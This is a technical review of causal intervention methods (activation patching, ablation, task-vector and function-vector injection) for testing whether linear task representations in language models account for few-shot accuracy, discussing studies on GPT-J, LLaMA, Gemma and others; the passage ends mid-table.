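# Causal intervention designs for testing whether linear task representations produce few-shot accuracy

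## The claim and the interventions that test it

Few-shot prompting is a way of getting a language model to do a task by putting a few solved examples in its input, with no change to the model's weights. Much of the research literature calls the same ability in-context learning. A very short few-shot prompt looks like this:

France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Kenya →

The two solved pairs are the demonstrations and "Kenya" is the query. A model that has picked up the pattern continues with "Nairobi", although the prompt never states the rule. Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries that the model answers correctly when demonstrations come first. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reports that GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, named the right capital 80% of the time with demonstrations and 19% when the prompt held only a country and an arrow.

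The demonstrations change how the model treats "Kenya". One explanation is that the model condenses them into a direction, or a small subspace, of its internal activations, and then uses that representation to produce the answer. Researchers test this explanation by changing activations partway through a run and measuring the change in accuracy.

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the state at the last token position after layer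 $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. Only attention heads move information between positions, so information from "France → Paris" has to pass through them to affect the model's prediction after "Kenya →". After the last layer, a decoder turns the final state at that position into probabilities for the next token.

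A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, while a single attention head typically works in 64 or 128, so different components can store information in different subspaces without interfering with one another. It is therefore natural to look for meaningful directions. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) state the linear representation hypothesis: models tend to extract properties of the input and represent them as directions in activation space. A linear task representation is the special case where the property is the task. "Country to capital" would be one value in some low-dimensional subspace, and "English to French" another.

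A task vector is any activation vector that researchers extract from few-shot prompts to represent the task. (The term also refers to differences between model weights, which are a separate subject.) A function vector is a task vector built by summing the average outputs of a selected set of attention heads. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that the function vector of a prompt with several demonstrations is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors for the individual demonstrations, and that this sum keeps much of the original vector's effect when added to prompts without demonstrations. This is roughly what we would expect from a linear task representation, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that vector to answer ordinary few-shot queries.

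### Three claims

Discussions of task vectors often run together three claims that need different experiments.

The trigger claim is that a vector can make the model do the task. An experimenter tests it by adding the vector to a run without demonstrations and checking whether the model now does the task, such as naming a country's capital. Todd and colleagues did this for six tasks, including that one, and average accuracy in GPT-J rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. This confirms the trigger claim for those tasks and that model.

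The use claim is that the model relies on this vector when it reads demonstrations. Showing that the vector can trigger the task does not establish this. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that a direction that shifts behaviour when added is a "control handle". It may not be a variable in the model's own computation, because an added vector may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut that ordinary runs never take. Testing the use claim therefore requires removing or overwriting the vector in a run that contains demonstrations.

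Hendel and colleagues gave a model demonstrations of one task and overwrote its task vector with the vector of a conflicting task. When the demonstrations asked for the last item of a list and the vector was for "first item", the model returned the first item 78% of the time. The vector evidently overrides the demonstrations when the two conflict. But a forced value can dominate a computation that would normally also draw on other sources, so this result is good evidence for the use claim but not proof, and removing the vector would be a more direct test.

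The share claim is that the vector accounts for a specific fraction of few-shot accuracy, say 80%. This fraction has to be measured against reference points, either by restoring the vector to a run that lacks it and measuring how much accuracy returns, or by removing it from a run that has it and measuring how much accuracy is lost. The two methods can give very different numbers for the same vector. Tigges and colleagues used removal to study sentiment in a setting without demonstrations. Ablating their sentiment direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy in classifying movie reviews.

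### Four interventions

Let $h$ be the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position in the run under test, called the recipient run. Each intervention changes an activation, and the rest of the run proceeds from the new value.

Patching replaces the activation with its value from another run, the donor run:

$$h \leftarrow h^{\text{donor}}$$

To replace only the part of $h$ that lies in a subspace, let $P$ be the projection onto that subspace and use $h \leftarrow h + P(h^{\text{donor}} - h)$. The rest of $h$ keeps its recipient value.

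Injection adds a task vector $v$, with a strength $\alpha$, to a run whose prompt does not demonstrate the task:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Some experiments replace the existing state with the vector instead of adding the vector to it. Hendel and colleagues do this in a run without demonstrations, so their injection is formally a patch.

Ablation replaces a component's output, here that of an attention head, with an uninformative value:

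$$a_{\ell j} \leftarrow 0 \quad \text{or} \quad a_{\ell j} \leftarrow \bar{a}_{\ell j}$$

where $\bar{a}_{\ell j}$ is the head's average output over some dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations.

Directional ablation removes only the component of $h$ along a direction, given by a vector $u$ of length one:

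$$h \leftarrow h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

Setting the component of $h = (3, 4)$ along $u = (1, 0)$ to zero gives $(0, 4)$. A variant sets that component to its average instead. Concept erasure goes further by transforming the activations so that no linear classifier can recover the task from them.

### Sufficiency and necessity

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the three runs that patching experiments usually compare. The clean run uses the ordinary prompt, the corrupted run uses an altered one, and the patched run uses the corrupted prompt with some activation restored from the clean run. For capitals, a corrupted prompt could be "France → Tokyo, Japan → Paris, Kenya →", which keeps all the words but pairs the example countries with the wrong capitals.

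If restoring the clean activation brings the right answers back, that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour. An experimenter can also do the reverse and write a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the right answers then disappear, the clean activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Ablating a component in the clean run also tests necessity, but with a cruder replacement value.

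An experiment can show that a representation is "sufficient" or "necessary" only under the conditions tested. "Sufficient" means that a specific change, at a specific layer and specific token positions, with a specific replacement value, restored one model's accuracy on one task while the rest of the run stayed as it was. "Necessary" needs the same qualifications.

In a small study, *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found that the result depends heavily on the token positions, layer and task pair chosen. They worked mainly with a 28-layer Llama model and eight simple tasks, and tried to switch the model from the task in its prompt to another by replacing its activations with average activations from the other task. Replacing the state at the last demonstration token did not switch the task at any of the 28 layers. Replacing the states at all demonstration tokens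 at layer 8 worked in 96% of 50 trials for one pair of tasks (the prompt demonstrated repeating a word, and the model put it in capitals instead). By layer 16 the effect had nearly vanished. Averaged over all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, the success rate was only 16.7%. The claim that "demonstration activations are sufficient to set the task" is therefore true for some of these combinations but not for most.

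The necessity result in the same study is just as narrow. Setting the last demonstration token's state to zero at layer 14 left accuracy at 100%, but all the other demonstrations were intact. This shows that the model could do without that one state in that run, but not whether it could do without the demonstration states as a group.

The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the result, because patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt only shuffles the capitals, both prompts still contain capitals, so a patch from the clean run may find the pairing of countries with capitals and miss whatever makes the model produce a city name at all. The method of corruption matters as well. In Zhang and Nanda's study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the subject's name produced a peak effect two to five times as high as swapping in another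 name.

### The recovery rate

The usual summary of a patching experiment is the recovery rate, the share of the accuracy gap between corrupted and clean prompts that the intervention restores:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose a model correctly names the capitals of 80 out of 100 countries with clean prompts and 20 with corrupted ones. After the experimenter patches in a candidate task representation, the model names 68. The recovery rate is (68 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 48/60, or 80%. A patch that does nothing scores 0%, one that restores clean accuracy scores 100%, and a harmful one scores below zero. Without subtracting the corrupted-prompt accuracy, a patch that did nothing would score 20/80, or 25%.

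The recovery rate also depends heavily on the baseline. Todd and colleagues kept only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, which fixes clean accuracy at 100%. Adding function vectors to GPT-J raised accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8% on prompts with shuffled labels, and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no demonstrations. Both gains are about 52 percentage points, but the recovery rate is 85% for the shuffled prompts and 55% for those without demonstrations. A claim that a vector "accounts for 85% of few-shot accuracy" is therefore incomplete without the baseline.

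To test whether the representation is necessary, the experimenter ablates it on the clean prompt, where the model scores 80. The invented 80% recovery rate does not determine the result, so it cannot establish necessity. Accuracy might drop to 32, a loss of 48/60, in which case the representation accounts for 80% of the gap on both tests. But the demonstrations might affect the answer by two routes, either of which is nearly enough alone. Corrupting the prompt disables both routes, which lowers the score to 20, and patching restores one, which raises it to 68. Ablating that route in the clean run leaves the other working, so accuracy falls only to 78, a loss of 2/60, or about 3% of the gap.

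So a representation can have a recovery rate of 80% even if the model barely needs it, without any measurement error. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate, a circuit that switches on if either input is on. In an AND gate, which needs both inputs, ablating one route in the clean run would lower accuracy from 80% to 20%, while restoring only that route in the corrupted run would leave accuracy at 20%. The route would be completely necessary but have a recovery rate of zero. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, therefore recommends both kinds of test, ablating a component where it is active and injecting high activations where it is not.

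### What the donor run already contains

A high recovery rate can also arise for a less interesting reason. The patched activation may carry the answer and not the task.

Suppose the donor run and the recipient run both end in "Kenya →", and only the donor's demonstrations are intact. In the later layers of the donor run, the state at the arrow may already encode "Nairobi". If it does, copying that state into the recipient run will restore the right answer even if the state contains nothing like "name the capital". After the last layer, patching the whole state at the last position reproduces the donor's output exactly, because the decoder uses only that state. The recovery rate there is therefore 100% in any transformer. Earlier layers are less clear-cut, but the problem can arise there too. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component patched at layer N has already received clean versions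 of everything in the layers before it.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, used a same-query donor of this kind. They chose a 73-dimensional subspace for its covariance with the target outputs and patched it at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, which recovered 78.8% of the accuracy gap. That is a lot for under 2% of the dimensions, but a subspace that mostly carried already computed answers could have produced the same result.

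Using a different query in the donor run removes the ambiguity. The layers that build the task vector can also attend to the query, so Hendel and colleagues extracted the vector from a prompt that ended in an unrelated dummy query. A state from "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Brazil →" may contain "Brasília" but not the answer for Kenya, so the remaining layers of the recipient run have to compute that answer. When they wrote such vectors into GPT-J runs whose prompts contained only the real country and an arrow, accuracy on capitals rose from 19% to 72%, compared with 80% with demonstrations. Copied answers cannot explain this increase, which is a recovery rate of 87% with the run without demonstrations as the baseline.

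Todd and colleagues create an averaged donor by taking the mean of each head's output over many prompts with different demonstrations and queries, which largely cancels out whatever is specific to any one prompt. As long as the test query is not in the averaging set, the average cannot contain its answer.

A task vector can contain whatever the prompts have in common, which need not be the task's rule. When Hendel and colleagues projected a country-to-capital vector from a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model onto the vocabulary, the top tokens included "capital" and "cities", but also "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". A vector that merely made city names more likely might raise accuracy on its own, since the model already associates Kenya with Nairobi. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode the task's output vocabulary, but that this information alone was not enough to reconstruct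 a working function vector.

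## Patching attention heads and token positions

A function vector is a sum of the outputs of selected attention heads. GPT-J has 448 heads, 16 in each of 28 layers. Todd and colleagues chose among them with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the demonstrations, the effect is the model's answer, and the intermediate variable is the output of one head at the last token of the prompt.

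### Finding the heads

The search begins with 100 correct ten-shot prompts for a task $t$, all of which the model answers correctly. For each head, Todd and colleagues averaged the output at the last token over this set of prompts, $P_t$:

$$\bar{a}^t_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, in which each input stands next to a randomly chosen output. During such a run they replaced the output of a single head with its average from the correct prompts and let the rest of the computation proceed. The head's causal indirect effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y_q$:

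$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^t_{\ell j})[y_q] - f(\tilde{p})[y_q]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\tilde{p})[y_q]$ is the probability the model assigns to $y_q$ given that prompt. If the model assigns "Nairobi" a probability of 0.20 given the shuffled prompt, and patching one head raises this to 0.26, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.06.

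Todd and colleagues repeated the measurement for every head on 25 shuffled prompts from each of 18 tasks, which for GPT-J means about 200,000 patched runs. The average indirect effect is the mean over prompts and then over tasks:

$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{18} \sum_{t=1}^{18} \frac{1}{25} \sum_{i=1}^{25} \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}_{t,i})$$

where $\tilde{p}_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th shuffled prompt for task $t$.

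The ten heads with the highest average make up the set $\mathcal{A}$, and the function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$$

The heads are the same for every task, but their averages differ. Ten was a practical choice because accuracy after injection levelled off at about that number on most tasks. The set was larger for larger models, reaching 100 heads in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. In GPT-J, the ten heads are mostly in the early-middle layers. From the last token, they attend mainly to the demonstrations' outputs ("Paris" and "Tokyo" in the capitals prompt).

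This procedure finds heads that help on their own, at the last token, on many tasks. It can miss two heads that work only together, since patching either one alone has no effect. It also gives a low rank to a head that matters a lot for one task and not at all for the other 17, so several later studies, including *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, run the search separately for each task.

A head can also suppress the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, used pairs of prompts with the same query but different demonstrated rules, and measured how far each head's direct contribution to the output moved the model towards the answer required by the clean prompt. Across two families of rules and three small Pythia models, Wang counted 54 cases of a head supporting the right answer and 27 of a head suppressing it. A ranking that keeps only the highest positive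 effects leaves the suppressing heads out of the function vector, although they respond to the demonstrations too. Averaging over tasks makes this worse, since in the smallest model a group of heads that suppressed right answers on a rule task supported them on antonyms. But the models did poorly on the rule tasks (the smallest got 54.6% on one, where guessing gives about 50%), so the balance may be different in a model that has learned the task from its prompt.

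Heads can also be chosen without patching. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks them by how far their output on task prompts departs from their expected output on general text. Seven to ten of the top ten heads stay the same when the extraction prompts change. This method needs no corrupted prompt, which avoids the problem described next, but a large departure from the expected output doesn't by itself show that a head affects the answer.

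### What shuffled labels leave in place

Shuffling the labels leaves the words, the query, the template and the number of demonstrations unchanged. A model that knows some geography can therefore still guess that the answer is a capital, and which capital it is.

Models often answer correctly even when the demonstrations' labels are shuffled. On queries that it answers correctly with ten proper demonstrations, GPT-NeoX still got 32.5% right with shuffled labels, compared with 6.7% with no demonstrations. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 52.3% on the same test, compared with 8.2%. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a distinction from earlier work between task recognition, which is recognising the set of possible outputs, and task learning, which is learning which output goes with which input. Shuffling the labels disrupts task learning but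 leaves much of task recognition intact.

The head search therefore has the same limitation as any patch between such prompts. A head that contributes only "answer with a city" scores close to zero, even if the model would fail without it. The average indirect effect measures what a head adds when the model already has the information about what kind of answer to give.

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested what the last token takes from the demonstrations' answers in Gemma-2 2B. An attention head reads a position through two vectors: a key, which determines how much attention the position gets, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. They replaced the answer tokens' keys and values with those from another prompt, but only where the last token reads them. When that prompt contained wrong answers of the right type, such as London for France,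 the model failed on four of five tasks. On the fifth, naming an athlete's sport, it kept more than 90% of its accuracy.

On a task like that, shuffling the prompt barely corrupts it, so a patched head has almost no gap to close. Todd and colleagues list the same task among the few on which adding a function vector to GPT-J had little effect. A search that missed heads carrying the output type could produce that result, although the two studies used different models and there may be other reasons. A stronger corruption, such as the random words that Bakalova and colleagues used elsewhere in their study, also removes the output type, so patching could detect such heads.

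### Replacing the states of the demonstrations

Todd and colleagues patched only at the last token, where the heads output the information they have read. Cheng and Zhang studied earlier positions. Their eight tasks were putting a word in capitals, giving its first letter, repeating it, counting its letters, doubling a number, labelling sentiment, giving an antonym and continuing a pattern. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached at least 96% accuracy on each task after five demonstrations.

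The first experiment used a simple probe, which computes the average state for each task and assigns a new state to the nearest average. From layer 4 onwards, the probe identified the task with 100% accuracy at both the last demonstration token and a separator token. At the first token of the query, its accuracy peaked at 83%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

However, patching any one of these positions alone never switched the task. Transfer, their term for an answer that is correct for the donor task, was 0% in all 28 layers at both the last demonstration token and the first query token. They report only one layer for the separator, where transfer was also 0%. A probe could therefore read the task perfectly from positions where patching produced no transfer.

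Replacing the states at all demonstration tokens at layer 8 did work for some pairs of tasks. Transfer was 96% when states from the task of putting words in capitals went into a word-repetition prompt. For that pair, replacing the states at only the demonstrations' output tokens gave 94% transfer, while replacing those at only the input tokens gave 0%. The best layer was at about 30% of the network's depth in all four models tested, but transfer for this pair ranged from 40% in Gemma-2 2B to 90% in two of the other models.

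This was one of the best pairs. The individual results in Cheng and Zhang's appendix average only 12.3%, even less than the 16.7% they report for all 56 ordered pairs. Of those pairs, 43 show no transfer at all and only seven reach 50%:

| Task in the prompt | Task of the donor states | Transfer (10 trials) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the word | Capitals | 90% |
| Count letters | Capitals | 80% |
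| Double the number | Capitals | 100% |
| Count letters | Repeat the word | 100% |
| Double the number | Repeat the word | 50% |
| Capitals | Count letters | 100% |
| Repeat the word | Count letters | 50% |

The 100% in the third row is doubtful. Capitalizing "5" gives "5", so the trial counts as a success whenever the model copies the number. Copying the query is also a common error when a model loses the task. Bakalova and colleagues often saw it in Gemma-2 after cutting the connection between the last token and the demonstrations' answers. The patch may therefore have destroyed the doubling task without installing another.

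Cheng and Zhang conclude that the task is spread over the output tokens and that each one contributes necessary information. They base this partly on a threshold in the number of tokens replaced. Averaged over three of the successful pairs, replacing seven output tokens gave 1% transfer, replacing ten gave 10%, and replacing all of them (about 19) gave 90%. But the recipient prompt demonstrates a different task, and replacing ten tokens leaves about nine that are still evidence for that task. The threshold may therefore only show how much contrary evidence the patch has to outweigh.

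Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, avoided this conflict by patching into prompts with random answers. Accuracy improved as they patched the answer tokens of more demonstrations. They also set answer tokens to zero in ordinary prompts. On country capitals, accuracy held until they had zeroed all of them, but on sorting strings by length it fell gradually. So the capitals task is spread out across many copies of the same information, and no single copy is necessary. The sorting task is closer to what Cheng and Zhang describe, because different examples contribute different information.

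Cheng and Zhang's own noise test also fits redundancy better than indispensable parts. Adding strong random noise to the last demonstration token did not reduce accuracy at any layer. Noise at the first query token removed 53–100% of accuracy in layers 0 to 14, and they infer that the query position is necessary. The position is surely necessary because that token is part of the question. A model that cannot identify the word to capitalize will fail even if its task representation is intact, so this result is weak evidence about where the task information is.

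Transfer was only 5% at layer 0 and 15% at layer 4, even though replacing every demonstration token near the input should be almost the same as swapping in another task's demonstrations. The likely reason is that each donor state is a mean over ten prompts with different words, and near the input such a mean doesn't represent any particular word. By layer 8, the states for one task seem to have enough in common for their average to be usable. This is some evidence for an abstract task signal, but the patch replaces dozens of complete 3,072-dimensional vectors, so it can't show that the signal is a direction or a small subspace.

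### Are the states output templates?

Cheng and Zhang propose that the demonstration tokens encode an output template, such as "one word" or "a word, then the same word again", rather than the task itself. Their evidence is that some small format changes block transfer. Transfer was 0% between "CAT" and "CAT." and between giving a word's length as "5" and as "five", but 90% between "cat cat" and "cat, cat". States from the repetition task worked in prompts that asked for two repetitions (100%) but not in prompts that asked for three or four (0%).

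When transfer fails after a change of format, the cause could be incompatible templates or misplaced states. The method copies states position by position. Adding a full stop after every answer makes each demonstration one token longer, so donor states can land on the wrong tokens, and the mismatch grows further into the prompt. Cheng and Zhang considered this objection and found no significant correlation between transfer and the difference in output length. However, their main counterexample is a pair whose outputs are nearly the same length, averaging 1.8 and 2.0 tokens, and elsewhere in the same paper they argue that token count drives transfer. Alignment does matter to some extent, since shuffling the donor positions lowered transfer for their best-studied pair from 95% to 55%.

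The wrong-pair experiment by Bakalova and colleagues is a better test because it keeps the format fixed. "France, London" has the same template as "France, Paris", and the answer is still a city. If answer tokens passed on only a template, swapping in states from such pairs should not hurt performance. Instead, the model failed on capitals and three other tasks, and on capitals it often named the wrong city. States from different but correct examples preserved performance. So in those four tasks, the answer tokens carry both the relation between input and output and the output type. The template account fits the task of matching athletes to sports reasonably well, because the correct types were enough there.

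### The last token of the prompt

Cheng and Zhang present their 0% result as applying to any single layer and position, but they tested only three positions. None was the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Out:" after which the model has to answer. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the large accuracy gains that Hendel and colleagues got by overwriting the state at that token and that Todd and colleagues got by adding function vectors there.

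Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, compared token positions within one design. They copied the state of each formatting token, one at a time, from few-shot prompts of the form "Q: … A: …" into the matching token of a prompt without demonstrations. In Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, copying the state of the colon just before the answer restored performance on most of 14 simple tasks. Copying the other tokens' states ("Q", the colon after it, the line break and "A") restored almost nothing, with a few exceptions, although a probe could identify the task from nearly all of them. The recipient prompt had no demonstrations that could conflict with the copied state, so conflict can't explain these failures.

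Li and colleagues also extended the head search to the other positions in Qwen3 models, ranking the heads again and building a separate function vector for each token. Again, only the last colon gave effective vectors. They couldn't get function vectors to work in Gemma 3, possibly because of how that model scales its residual stream.

A state may contain useful information even if patching it at one position fails. When Li and colleagues copied the state from the colon after "Q" to the last colon, it partly restored performance on some tasks, though the same content had little effect in its original position. The effect of a patch therefore depends on both what the state contains and what later layers do with a state at that position.

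The two kinds of successful patch also work at different depths. In LLaMA-7B, Zheng and colleagues found that patching the answer tokens of all demonstrations worked best at layers 6–10, and patching the last token worked best at layers 12–15. This suggests that information collects at the answer tokens before it reaches the last token. The head search supports the same route. When Bakalova and colleagues ran it for each of their tasks in Gemma-2 2B, the top ten heads were mostly ones that carry information from answer tokens to the last token. The weighted-sum result is also consistent with this route. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* computed a vector for each demonstration by masking attention so that the last token could see only that demonstration and the query. Weighted sums of these vectors matched the full function vector with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925.

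Some tasks need a more complex route. Bakalova and colleagues cut every connection except those from each example's input to its answer, and from the answers and the query to the last token. Three tasks kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy, but the capitals and capitalisation tasks dropped below 60%. They had to restore connections between examples, which mainly carry information about the types of input and output, to recover most of the loss. The window at 30% of depth isn't universal either. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports patching effects at the answer tokens as late as layers 35 and 38 of the 42-layer Gemma-2 9B, on addition problems whose example answers are all off by one.

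Some tasks may never be condensed into a single state at the last token. On country capitals in LLaMA-7B, Zheng and colleagues got 92% accuracy with an averaged last-token vector, slightly more than the 86% with real demonstrations. On sorting random strings by length, real demonstrations gave 80%, while patching the last token reached at most 56% and patching the answer tokens 65%. This comparison favors the answer tokens, because that patch went into a prompt full of randomly assigned zeros and ones, while the last-token patch went into a prompt with no demonstrations. Failed last-token patches often produced something other than a zero or a one, so part of the nine-point difference may come from the recipient prompt rather than the patched states.

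## Injecting an extracted task vector

In an ordinary few-shot run, every layer can draw on both the demonstrations and the query. The model could therefore be doing almost anything with them, including comparing the new query directly with each example. Hendel and colleagues propose a simpler structure. If $T$ is the model, $S$ the demonstrations and $x$ the query, then

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

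$\mathcal{A}$ turns the demonstrations into a vector $\theta$ that doesn't depend on the query, and $f$ applies $\theta$ to the query without using the demonstrations again. "In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" suggests that the first $L$ layers compute $\theta$ at the last arrow in the prompt, and that the remaining layers apply it to the query.

### Running the two halves separately

If this is right, running the two halves in separate prompts should give roughly the same answers as an ordinary few-shot run. For the query "Kenya", the procedure is:

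1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Brazil →".
2. Save the state at the final arrow after layer $L$. This is $\theta$.
3. Run the model on "Kenya →" alone, and overwrite the arrow's state after layer $L$ with $\theta$.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and take the most likely next token as the answer.

The dummy query keeps the answer for Kenya out of $\theta$. Hendel and colleagues tried blocking attention to the query instead, but this worked poorly, and they don't explain why. Perhaps the model enters an unusual state when it has nothing to apply the rule to.

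If the second run included the demonstrations, the layers after $L$ could read them directly, and the experiment might succeed even if $\theta$ contained very little information about the task. With only "Kenya →" in the prompt, all information from the demonstrations has to come through $\theta$, a single vector of 4,096 numbers in GPT-J.

The choice of $L$ matters because the injected state contains no information about Kenya. The layers after $L$ must retrieve the query from its own position and then compute the answer. If $L$ is too low, the arrow's state does not yet encode the task, and if it is too high, too few layers remain to use it. Hendel and colleagues tested different layers on a development set and chose the most accurate. The best layer was a similar intermediate one in all their LLaMA models, although these range from 32 to 60 layers.

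"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested injection on 18 tasks with one-token answers, using seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Injection kept about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, while accuracy with neither demonstrations nor injection was only 10–20%. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, average accuracy was 15% at baseline, 79% with injection and 87% with demonstrations, so injection kept about 90% of few-shot accuracy.

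The averages conceal a lot of variation:

| Model and task | No demonstrations | Injected | Few-shot | Recovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 13B, verb to "-ing" form | 0% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Pythia 2.8B, Spanish to English | 8% | 76% | 82% | 92% |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 10% | 26% | 76% | 24% |
| LLaMA 30B, first item of a list | 96% | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| Pythia 12B, next letter | 15% | 96% | 76% | 133% |

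The result for the "-ing" form is very clear. The list result is uninformative because the model returns the first item even without demonstrations, which leaves almost no accuracy for injection to restore. In the last row, injection beats the real demonstrations by 20 percentage points, so an injected run does not always reproduce the behavior of a few-shot run. One possible reason is that the model sometimes copies from the demonstrations by mistake, which it cannot do in an injected run.

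### Demonstrations that conflict with the vector

Injecting the vector into a prompt without demonstrations would not reveal whether the model normally relies on some other route from the demonstrations to the answer, because there are no demonstrations for that route to use. The conflict test addresses this by injecting a vector for task B into a prompt that demonstrates task A.

In three tests, a vector for one task was injected into a prompt that demonstrated another. The model did the injected task 78% of the time when the switch was from "last item" to "first item", 77% when it was from giving the next letter of the alphabet to capitalising letters, and 95% when it was from the past tense to the "-ing" form. Without injection, the model did the demonstrated task correctly 92–96% of the time.

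This is stronger evidence about normal few-shot runs because the recipient is a normal few-shot run up to layer $L$. After that layer, the model can still attend to the demonstrations. If the later layers mainly used the demonstrations directly, the model should have continued with task A.

The pair involving the first item of a list is less convincing than the other two, because models often return that item by default. When the prompt contains only the list and an arrow, GPT-J does so 30% of the time and LLaMA 30B 96% of the time. A vector that merely destroyed the effect of the demonstrations might therefore produce "first item" fairly often. That can't explain the other two pairs, since the models almost never capitalise a letter or produce an "-ing" form without demonstrations.

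The experiment doesn't prove that the vector is necessary in few-shot runs. Overwriting the arrow's state forces task B on the later layers, but it also deletes everything the demonstrations had contributed to that state by layer $L$. That could include a second signal for task A that would have been enough on its own. Hendel and colleagues report only how often the model did task B, so the failures in the capitalisation test (23%) could be mostly next letters, which would mean that the demonstrations retained some influence, or something else.

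Both experiments also replace the entire state, so neither shows that the task information lies along a direction.

### Adding a function vector

Todd and colleagues added their function vectors to the last token's state instead of overwriting it. The recipient state keeps its own contents, and the addition has to shift the model towards the task. They added each vector about a third of the way through the network, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J. Average accuracy over six tasks was:

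| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled labels | With function vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

On 34 further tasks, accuracy without demonstrations reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B after injection.

Todd and colleagues scored only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations. This is reasonable for measuring how much of the model's few-shot ability the vector carries, since no task vector can supply a capital that the model doesn't know. But it makes 57.5% a share of the model's few-shot successes rather than its accuracy on the whole task, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the accuracies that Hendel and colleagues report. The filter also excludes any query that the model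 gets right with the vector but wrong with demonstrations. Todd and colleagues found similar results when they included the queries the model gets wrong.

Accuracy after injection is higher on prompts with shuffled labels, which still show the format and the kind of answer required. It also differs a lot by task. In a separate set of GPT-J runs without demonstrations, it was 83.2% for capitals and 19.7% for the past tense.

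A simpler vector did much worse. Todd and colleagues averaged the last token's whole state over many few-shot prompts and added this average to GPT-J. Accuracy reached 79.5% on shuffled prompts but only 9.5% on prompts without demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues got good results in the same model with whole states from the same position, but they overwrote the recipient's state. Adding a whole average state instead mixes everything else it contains with what is already there. The layer may matter too, since the average state for antonyms reached 24.3% when Todd and colleagues added it at layer 12. The weak result is therefore better evidence that adding whole states is a poor method than that the states lack task information.

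Todd and colleagues also injected the antonym vector into ordinary sentences. They added it at the last token of the prompt and at each generated token, and counted a success if the correct antonym appeared within five tokens. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x 67.7% of the time, up from 0.3% without the vector. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the rate rose from 2.4% to 52.7%, even though the correct completion is a synonym. So the vector does not depend on the question-and-answer format it was extracted from, and it can override a prompt that specifies a different task.

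An injected task vector can also have effects beyond the demonstrated task. The English-to-French demonstrations had only paired single words, but with the vector extracted from them, GPT-J completed 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours", and in another case it continued in French for the rest of the sentence.

### Replications on newer models

Later studies have confirmed that both methods can work, but they have also found many models and tasks where they don't. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They injected vectors into prompts without demonstrations and compared the result with accuracy after five demonstrations. These are the shares of model-task pairs that reached a given fraction of five-shot accuracy:

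| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
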